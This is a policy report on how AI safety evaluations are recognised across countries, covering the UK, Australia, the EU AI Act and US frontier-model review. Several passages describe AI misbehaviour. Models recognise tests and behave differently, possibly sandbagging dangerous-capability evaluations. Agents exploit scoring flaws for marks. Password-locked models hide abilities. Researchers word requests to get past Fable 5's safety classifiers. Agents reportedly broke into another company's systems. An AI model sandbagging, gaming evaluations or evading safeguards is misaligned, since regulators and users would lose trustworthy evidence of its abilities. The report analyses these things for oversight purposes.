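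AI testing in Britain still depends on developers' consent. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that no legislation underpins the UK AI Security Institute's testing, and that independent evaluators lack guaranteed access to models. A regulator abroad therefore needs to know what the developer allowed the institute to see.

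In July 2026 the network published shared advice for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says evaluators should always grade answers with the same criteria and the same grader, but can vary how they obtain the answers to suit the purpose of the test. When they want to measure the best a model can do, a prompt that suits one model may be unfair to another, so they may have to adapt the set-up to each model and record every change.

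The guidance leaves out most of the tests that matter for dangerous abilities. It doesn't cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person with a task, or tests of how a model tends to behave, though it refers readers to other documents for some of these. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. For now, the network's shared advice is most useful for question-and-answer tests, while governments worry most about models that act for hours on their own.

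Reporting standards have a similar gap. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the context to which its results apply. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, it also accepts that evaluators may have to withhold some details, such as datasets on cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is sensible, because published questions could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. But a foreign regulator may then have to trust scores on the most dangerous subjects without seeing the questions.

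### One model, several scores

The test set-up can greatly change a model's score. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. On one day in September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another.

The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the puzzle, passes on its moves and manages what it can remember. The foundation got the lower score with its standard harness, which is the same for models from every developer. It got the higher score with a harness that had features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, its record of earlier steps. In a long puzzle, a model that loses track of what it has tried may repeat its mistakes, so managing that record better can raise the score without changing the model's weights.

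Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%. The result from the laboratory using the developer's harness would trigger the rule and the result from the one using the standard harness would not, although neither laboratory had made a mistake. The standard harness is fairer for comparing developers, but the higher score is more relevant to a safety threshold because customers and attackers can also build better harnesses. A foreign laboratory without the developer's tools could seriously underestimate what the model can do.

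Scores can also change after a test ends. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, published three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. A time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

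One set of runs can give three different horizons. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves 40 properly, fails 40, and gets full marks on the other 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. If the evaluator counts those 20 as failures, the success rate is 40% and the horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If it counts them as successes, the rate is 60% and the horizon is longer. If it leaves them out, the model has solved 40 of 80 tasks and the horizon is 16 hours. Each method measures something somewhat different, so a regulator that receives only the final number can't tell what it means.

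### When a model recognises the test

A laboratory can measure and report everything correctly and still be wrong about how a model will behave in use, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently. Test questions are often tidier than real requests, or describe companies and people that obviously don't exist. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Both did better on agent tasks than on chats. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

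A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested does harm only if the model then behaves differently. It might deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities or, in a test of its conduct, follow rules that it would break elsewhere. The certificate would then describe how the model behaves when it detects a test.

Volkswagen's diesel cars show what happens when many countries accept a misleading test result. Software in the cars detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions while it lasted. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Approval from one EU country allowed Volkswagen to sell a car in all of them, so each country that relied on that approval accepted the same error. Repeating the test in more laboratories wouldn't have revealed the discrepancy, which researchers found by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's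 engineers designed the software to behave differently during tests, but an AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

The best argument against a single worldwide test is that a model could pass everywhere by recognising one style of test. Repeated reviews add little if the same trick works on all of them. Regulators could get more from one another by each running different tests and publishing the results in a common format. That would make scores harder to compare, but it would also make the trick less likely to work everywhere. Evaluators could also keep some questions private, use tasks from real work and, with white-box access, check the model's internals for signs that it has recognised the test.

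### Comparing the laboratories

In other fields, laboratories find out how much they disagree by measuring the same thing. For example, an organiser sends each laboratory a sample of the same contaminated water and compares the results with one another and with the known concentration of the contaminant. The standard ISO 5725 distinguishes repeatability, the variation when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which also includes the differences between laboratories.

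The distinction matters to a regulator because a laboratory can get similar scores each time it repeats a test, yet consistently score higher or lower than other laboratories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that many laboratories run a hacking test on one model. When a laboratory repeats the test, its scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The laboratories' average scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. A single score from a randomly chosen laboratory then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 6²), or about 6.3 points. The difference between two such scores from different laboratories has a standard deviation of about 9 points, because both scores vary.

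Suppose a regulator forbids release at a score of 50% and a foreign laboratory reports 42%. Judging by that laboratory's own repeats, the model is well below the limit, but there is nearly a one-in-five chance that a domestic laboratory would have scored it above 50%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the regulator would have to accept foreign results only up to about 35%. This stricter cutoff would block some acceptable models, so reducing the disagreement between laboratories would help developers as well as regulators.

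A useful comparison for AI would need more than the two or three institutes that have led joint tests so far, since the spread among three laboratories is a poor guide to the spread among thirty. The developer would have to give all of them the same frozen version of the model and the same access to it. Running the comparison twice would be informative. In one round, every laboratory would use an identical set-up, so any differences would come from grading, mistakes or chance. In the other, each would try to get the best performance it could from the model, which would show how much the results depend on the evaluators' skill.

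The organiser would also need a model with a known ability, like the water sample with a known concentration. Nobody knows the full extent of a frontier model's abilities, but researchers can train a model to hide an ability they have already measured. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, training models to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. A laboratory without the password could try to recover the hidden ability, and the organiser would know how much the laboratory had missed. This would be only a partial check, because a model might hide an ability in other ways.

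Laboratories would have to repeat the exercise as models and harnesses changed, and include the agent tests that the network's guidance leaves out. Governments could let foreign staff run secret tests at a secure site without taking the questions home. The EU's code of practice already calls for evidence that model evaluations are reproducible, as NAAIMES notes, so such results have a legal use. A regulator would still have to set its own threshold.

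### Would Australia accept a foreign evaluator?

Australia may soon have to decide whether to accept another country's AI test results. On 10 November 2026 its government announced a law that would require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models. The companies would also have to manage serious risks, maintain security controls, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hadn't published a draft or explained what the evaluation would involve.

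Officials said Australia's own AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Attorney-General's Department said the institute had begun testing frontier systems by July. Under that plan, a developer with a British or American report would still face an Australian evaluation, though the institute could use the foreign results to shorten it.

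A parliamentary committee has since suggested a different approach. Its final report envisages evaluators working inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee suggests that a company training its models abroad could instead meet these duties by working with the international network's institutes or with "related organisations". This could become the normal route, since the leading developers train their models mainly outside Australia. The recommendation is not law, and the government could reject it.

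If the government accepts the committee's approach, the law would have to specify which institutes qualify and whether "related organisations" include private evaluators. It would also have to state whether Australian officials receive the full results or only a summary, and whether they can order another test. WTO members have a duty to accept equivalent foreign assessments whenever possible, which would favour the committee's approach if that duty applies to AI models at all.

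If Australia relied on the network, a developer in California might have to admit British evaluators because of an Australian law. The British institute has no legal power to enter an AI company, but Australia could require companies to give the institute access as a condition of doing business in Australia. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set clear capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models. Australia would need to apply these requirements to foreign evaluators too, and it does not yet have a laboratory comparison that would show who meets them.

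## The European Union: one assessment for 27 countries, but not for frontier models

Australia would need a new law before it could rely on foreign evaluators, but the 27 EU countries already have to accept one another's assessments of many products. The EU's 2024 AI Act extends this to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or recognises faces in a crowd. A company that completes the assessment once can sell its system in all 27 countries. Frontier models fall under a different part of the Act, which offers no certificate and requires no approval before release.

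### Requirements, standards and the CE mark

The AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems in much the same way as the EU has regulated toys, lifts and machines since the 1980s. The law states its requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system needs suitable training data, an appropriate level of accuracy, automatic logs and a way for a person to oversee it. European standards committees then work out details that an engineer can check. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has listed in the EU's official journal, gets a presumption of conformity. The authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not.

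The presumption is most useful where the requirement is vague. A system that makes one false match in every 10,000 faces may be accurate enough for a small cinema, but a stadium that scans 60,000 people would stop about six innocent visitors at every game. Without a standard, the company and an inspector could argue for months about whether six is too many. A standard can at least specify how to measure the error rate.

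Who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system. The dates below come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it before sale | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition in crowds | The company itself if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
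| Systems for hiring, education, credit and other listed uses | The company itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, where product law requires an outside assessor | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| A frontier model on its own | Nobody under this procedure | Separate duties since August 2025 |

A company that sells hiring software therefore checks its own work, draws up the documents and signs a declaration, which is not certification as ISO defines it.

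For AI inside products, the high-risk label depends on whether the product's own law already requires an outside assessor. The people who wrote those laws were thinking mainly about hazards such as fire, crushing and electric shock. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this classification neglects risks specific to AI. A product with harmless mechanical parts could escape the high-risk class even if its software gave dangerous advice. The paper also points out that the Act's procedure doesn't apply to vehicles, which have their own approval rules. The Omnibus has since moved machinery into the same group as vehicles, and the Commission has to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

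### A face-recognition system for stadiums

Suppose a company in Seoul wants to sell European football clubs a camera system that picks out banned fans as the crowd comes in. The system compares every face with a list, so it counts as remote biometric identification. (Unlocking a phone with your face doesn't, because the phone only checks that you are who you claim to be.)

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, part of an online guide to the Act, the company may assess the system itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards or, where the Commission has issued them, substitute rules called common specifications. If neither exists, the company must go to a notified body. It can choose any notified body in the EU, unless the system is for police or immigration authorities, in which case a public authority assesses it.

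The European Commission's *Annex VII* then requires the company to submit one set of documents on the camera system and another on the company's quality management system, meaning the procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products. The company must also declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which stops it from applying to several and keeping the most favourable decision.

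The notified body can demand full access to the company's training and test data where relevant. If the company's tests are inadequate, the notified body can ask for more and must run its own where appropriate. It can also examine the trained model, including its weights, but only after every other reasonable way to settle the question has failed. The UK AI Security Institute has weaker rights over frontier models, which it can test only if the developer agrees.

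If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for a system of this kind. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Clubs in Warsaw and Lisbon can buy it on the same certificate. Inspectors in either country can still check the system and order it off the market if it breaks the rules. If the system fails the notified body's assessment because of poor training data, the company has to retrain it before applying again.

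The notified body continues to audit the company and must assess any later change that could affect compliance. It decides whether the change needs a full new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A system that keeps learning in use can change without a new assessment if the company described the changes in advance and the notified body assessed them in the initial assessment. That could work for a camera system that adjusts to new lighting, but it would help much less with a general-purpose model, because its developer can't list in advance what further training will change.

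Annex VII sets no deadline for the notified body's decision, so how long approval takes depends largely on how busy the chosen body is. The company also pays the body that assesses it. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this arrangement, and it has already caused problems in the EU with medical implants.

### Late standards and missing assessors

The Seoul company can't yet complete this procedure in practice. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, doesn't cover everything the Act requires of a quality management system, so European committees have been writing a separate standard. This makes it less likely that a company could satisfy every regulator with the same audit.

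Notified bodies are also scarce. An assessor can issue certificates under the Act only after a member state designates it, which is a separate step from accreditation. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the British Standards Institution (BSI) started a pilot service for biometric AI in October 2026, while still working towards designation. Until then, its assessments can only help a company prepare. DEKRA, a German testing company, had gained Dutch accreditation for the same work by March, but it hadn't announced a designation either.

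These two shortages make each other worse. Without harmonised standards, companies that sell biometric systems can't assess their own products, so they need notified bodies that do not yet exist. If the duties had started on 2 August 2026 as planned, such a company could have finished a system but had no lawful way to sell it.

The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The change took effect only six days before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed to tie the new start date to when standards and assessors were ready, but the final law sets fixed dates. Companies can plan for a fixed date more easily, but the same problem will return in December 2027 if the standards are late again.

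The Omnibus also tries to increase the number of assessors. A body can apply once for designation under both the AI Act and another product law, if the other law provides for this. Suitably qualified notified bodies for products such as medical devices may assess the AI inside them right away, but have to apply for designation under the AI Act by January 2028. Applicants also have to specify which technologies they can assess, which should keep them from certifying systems outside their expertise. The list of technologies has a separate code for systems built on general-purpose models.

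Systems already on sale get a generous exemption. If the Seoul company sells its first stadium system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without a certificate until it makes a significant change, although a system intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to release early and then avoid changing their software, even when an update would make it safer.

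### What an assessment might cost

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value, which the Commission assumed was about €170,000.

The quality management system costs much more. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. A company that already has such a system, as makers of medical devices do, would pay only to extend it. A large company can also spread the cost over many products, while a start-up may have only one.

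The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned in 2021 that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000 and that the economy would lose €31 billion over five years. The first figure roughly equals the study's highest set-up cost plus one year of maintenance. The study's researchers objected that only a small share of AI systems would be high-risk and that many companies already did much of the required work. They were probably right about the total for the economy, but a start-up with one high-risk product and no quality management system could still face costs close to €400,000.

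All these estimates predate the final text of the Act, and none is based on completed assessments. They count mainly staff time and fees, so they leave out the sales a company loses while it waits for a notified body. They are also of little use for frontier models, which cost far more than €170,000 to develop and don't go through this procedure.

### Could an assessor in Seoul do the work?

The Seoul company might prefer an assessor in its own city, which could easily visit its offices and read its documents in Korean. *Article 39* of the AI Act allows this if the EU has an agreement with the assessor's country and the assessor either meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. EU law would still define the requirements, so South Korea would not need to adopt the Act.

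The European Commission's *Recital 127*, an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law, gives the reasoning behind this rule. It refers to the EU's commitments under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade and says the Commission should actively pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries.

The EU has mutual recognition agreements with countries including Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, but each covers only the types of product it lists, and none appears to list AI systems yet. The American agreement covers radio equipment, but that would do little to bring AI systems under it. Under the Omnibus, an AI product doesn't become high-risk just because it needs an outside assessment for radio interference. In August 2025 the EU and the United States promised to make conformity assessment easier in more industrial sectors, but they didn't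 name AI systems among them.

American trade officials have complained for years that EU product law shuts out competent assessors in countries without a recognition agreement. They point out that American agencies often let foreign laboratories apply on the same terms as domestic ones. The AI Act extends the European approach to a field where many of the leading companies are American. A foreign company that has passed an assessment at home may have to pay for a similar one in Europe, while a European company that sells only in Europe pays for just one.

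The EU replies that it treats all companies alike. The Act applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based (see the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A French company with the same camera system would need the same certificate. Most of the listed high-risk uses require only self-assessment, which a company can do from anywhere. Foreign assessors can also set up a subsidiary in the EU, as BSI did in the Netherlands to keep certifying medical devices after Brexit.

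Equal treatment is a good answer to a charge of discrimination, but it doesn't show that a second assessment makes anyone safer. Under WTO rules, members should accept equivalent foreign assessments whenever possible, and the EU has too few assessors of its own. Recognising competent assessors in Seoul or Boston could shorten the wait for European companies too. But the EU has reason to be cautious, because a certificate from a careless foreign assessor would be valid in all 27 countries.

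### What frontier developers have to do

The AI Act doesn't require an outside body to assess frontier models, so compulsory assessment of that kind can't be the trade barrier for them. The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" and places extra duties on the most capable, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

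Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Neither duty applies to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk also have to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. They also have to notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, so the Commission should learn about new frontier models before release.

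A developer doesn't need the Commission's agreement to release a model. Most of the leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Under the code, a developer normally gives a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on sale. The developer doesn't have to wait for a response, and a lack of objection from the AI Office doesn't count as approval.

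The code also gives developers weaker legal protection than a harmonised standard would. Developers can use it to show how they comply, but the European Parliament and Council state that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Regulators outside the EU could reuse parts of the safety report, but the EU has no certificate for them to recognise.

The Act comes closest to certifying a frontier developer's work when the developer builds a high-risk system on its own model. If OpenAI built the stadium system on its own model and needed an outside assessment, the AI Office would be responsible for the assessment but would have to entrust it to a notified body, at OpenAI's expense. The certificate would cover the stadium system, and OpenAI could still sell the underlying model for other uses without a certificate.

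It is odd that a company may need an outside assessor for software that recognises banned football fans, but not for a model that might help someone attack a power station. One reason is that the EU based its procedure on products with a stated purpose. A notified body can check how often a stadium system confuses two faces, but no agreed test covers everything a frontier model might do. This is a good reason not to copy the stadium procedure for frontier models, but a weaker reason not to require a narrower review before release, such as one of a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks.

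### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation and order a developer to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The AI Office can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, according to Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026). This power is the closest to refusing approval, but the AI Office would usually use it after release.

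Its first reported steps were mostly preparatory. It set up a public complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers and a way for companies that build on a model to report its developer, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*. A panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting, and the AI Office has appointed Oxford professor Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser.

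Since 2025, the AI Office has held technical discussions with developers about compliance. The European Commission describes these as its first tool of choice and said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Discussions can fix a problem faster than a legal case, and developers may share more when they aren't defending themselves. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a private discussion made a model safer, and foreign regulators can't rely on results they haven't seen.

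The Commission has been more confrontational under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over its Grok tool after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU has since amended the AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

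The AI Act requires no approval for frontier models, but other EU laws can still delay a release. In 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot by about a month after the Irish data protection authority said it had received too little information. No law required the authority's approval, but Google preferred to wait. A developer that expects a dispute with the AI Office might do the same, and it would be hard to tell this from an ordinary business delay.

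Because the AI Office relies on enforcement after release, it needs enough staff to notice problems quickly. Pour Demain, a think tank, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The think tank recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but doesn't specify how many staff.

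## The United States: federal review before release and state audit laws

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so American oversight comes from the president and the states. President Trump has set up a voluntary review before release, led mainly by security agencies, and his administration has once used export controls to force a model off the market. Several states require developers to publish how they manage serious risks, and Illinois will add annual audits. The federal measures can delay a model's release, which the state laws mostly can't do. Because most leading developers are American, a federal delay also affects users in other countries, which have no say in it.

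### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models cross the threshold. The order doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, so a model that was dangerous in those fields but poor at hacking would fall outside it.

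A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and they can choose those partners together. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to design this arrangement in consultation with the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models.

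Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 30 days as the time before a model becomes public. The order instead counts them back from the release to partners, and it sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one. For example, a developer could give the government a model on 1 September, let a bank and an electricity company use it from 1 October, and open it to everyone in November.

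The length of the review changed during drafting. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that the original draft asked for access up to 90 days before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). These figures look more like negotiating positions than estimates of how long the tests take. Trump had planned to sign a version on 21 May but pulled back because he feared it would hurt American competitiveness.

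The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A developer can therefore lawfully release a model without the review. Even so, Crowell & Moring consider the order the most far-reaching federal step into the AI market so far. President Biden's 2023 order compelled developers of the largest models to notify the government and share safety test results, but it did not call for them to hand over the models.

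The promise not to create a licence restricts only what officials may do under that section. They keep their powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### What the government can do in 30 days

Unlike most pre-market approval, the review can be useful even if nobody changes the model. Crowell & Moring explain that the White House wants to use the time before release to find and fix weaknesses in other people's software. A medicines regulator, by contrast, uses the waiting time to decide whether a drug is good enough to sell.

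A company that makes control software for water utilities, for example, can use early access to a covered model to search its own code, find a serious flaw and send its customers a patch before attackers can use the same model. The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate such searches and the distribution of patches. Fixing flaws before attackers have the model is about the clearest benefit that delaying a frontier model could have. The government could measure this benefit by counting the serious flaws that companies fixed during each review.

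How much defenders gain from a 30-day head start depends on how fast they install patches and what attackers already have. A small utility may need months, and some old equipment can't take updates, so 30 days will often be too short. If a rival developer released a similar model the month before, defenders no longer have a head start.

The head start also goes mainly to organisations that the American government helps to choose. A water company in Portugal would benefit if its American supplier sent the patch to every customer, but it couldn't search its own systems with the model unless it was on the list. The Portuguese government would also find it hard to rely on the American review. British and American institutes have shared findings from their joint tests, but a foreign regulator would learn little from being told that a model is below a classified threshold.

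### The Fable 5 suspension

The government intervened against Anthropic before the order's voluntary arrangement existed. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and times are in US Eastern Time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals |
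| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lost access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the export controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Amazon researchers had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities despite these safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The directive came after the government learned of their report.

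The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

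Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 10 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Few regulators can remove a product worldwide that quickly, and the government could do so only because the model ran on servers that Anthropic or its business partners controlled.

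Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are a poor tool against methods of bypassing a model's safeguards, which work equally well for Americans. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital's security team in Hamburg lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to establish the nationality of AI users. If many companies start checking nationality, a future directive could cut off only foreigners.

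### Did the suspension make Fable 5 safer?

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published no scores with this statement, so outsiders can't tell how much the new classifier added.

The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it stops a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. As a hypothetical example, if programmers send ten million harmless requests a day and the new classifier wrongly stops one more in every 500, an extra 20,000 requests a day go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors, but they continue after the suspension, along with any protection the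 classifier provides.

Anthropic argues that the weakness was minor. It reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 became unavailable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison is the right one, and anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could repeat it.

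Still, the government had some reason to worry. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so if they failed badly, the public would get capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. An official who learned that researchers had got past the safeguards at all might reasonably fear that the next method would unlock more. Anthropic had also conceded that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

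This could justify a few days of urgent testing. If the other models could do the same things, the 18 days it took to lift the controls are harder to justify, but nobody outside the government can settle this without its evidence.

The suspension also suggests that developers can't rely much on tests before release. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the launch, one narrow finding led to the model's removal. A certificate from a government that acts this way would be much more useful if it stated what kind of finding could cancel it.

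### What users lost

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. They could still use its other models, so they lost only what Fable 5 could do beyond Opus 4.8. The timing of the directive also limited the damage, since it came three days after launch, when few businesses can have rebuilt much around the model. The same order a year after launch would have disrupted far more work.

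Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer than some American ones. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that on 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use it again. When the export controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, domestic and international. These partners use Mythos 5 to defend software against attacks, so a delay meant to improve security also made it harder for some of them to do that work.

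Mutual recognition could not have helped customers abroad, because Anthropic has to obey the American government wherever its customers live. Regulators in Europe and Asia could not have kept Fable 5 available even if all of them had been satisfied with it. If the American government refuses to allow an American model, that refusal already applies worldwide without any treaty.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

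OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a limited group. The government had asked it to restrict the model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI was free to refuse, but the government had been willing to take a competitor's model off the market.

Such a delay is hard to measure because developers also choose staged releases themselves, as Anthropic did in April when it gave an earlier Mythos model to a small group of companies and security researchers. If OpenAI would have started with a small group anyway, the government's request delayed its other customers little, but if it had been ready to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, those customers waited because of the request. A public record of such requests, with dates and reasons, would help researchers tell these cases apart.

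### The framework nobody outside can read

A White House official told Semafor that the officials had finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. Three days later the White House presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported that evening that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so the public knows about it only from people who attended the meeting or heard about it.

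Nolan (2026) outlines the framework in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the one they will launch. Officials from several agencies then review it together.

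Requesting a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant, because the tests cover the safeguards that customers will encounter. It also means that reviewers find problems late. If they find one on day 25, the developer has to either postpone a launch it has already prepared or release the model with a known fault.

During the review, the developer reportedly has to keep the model in a secure environment, log all access and limit its own employees' use of it. Besides the 30-day wait, these restrictions could slow the leading developers' research, because they use their unreleased models for it. The restrictions could also prevent some accidents. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI agents running partly on an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems.

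Models with published weights appear to fall outside the framework. Nolan points out that this excludes Chinese open-weight models, which worry US officials most. A review before release would arguably be most useful for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once their weights are published. But Chinese developers have little reason to take part in a voluntary American framework.

### A licence without published criteria

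Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" that the administration is creating behind closed doors. He expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden administration. Developers may legally refuse to take part and release their models anyway, so the law does not require a license. But Thierer's description of the choice they face is fairly accurate, because they know the government can remove a model after release but don't know what would lead it to do so.

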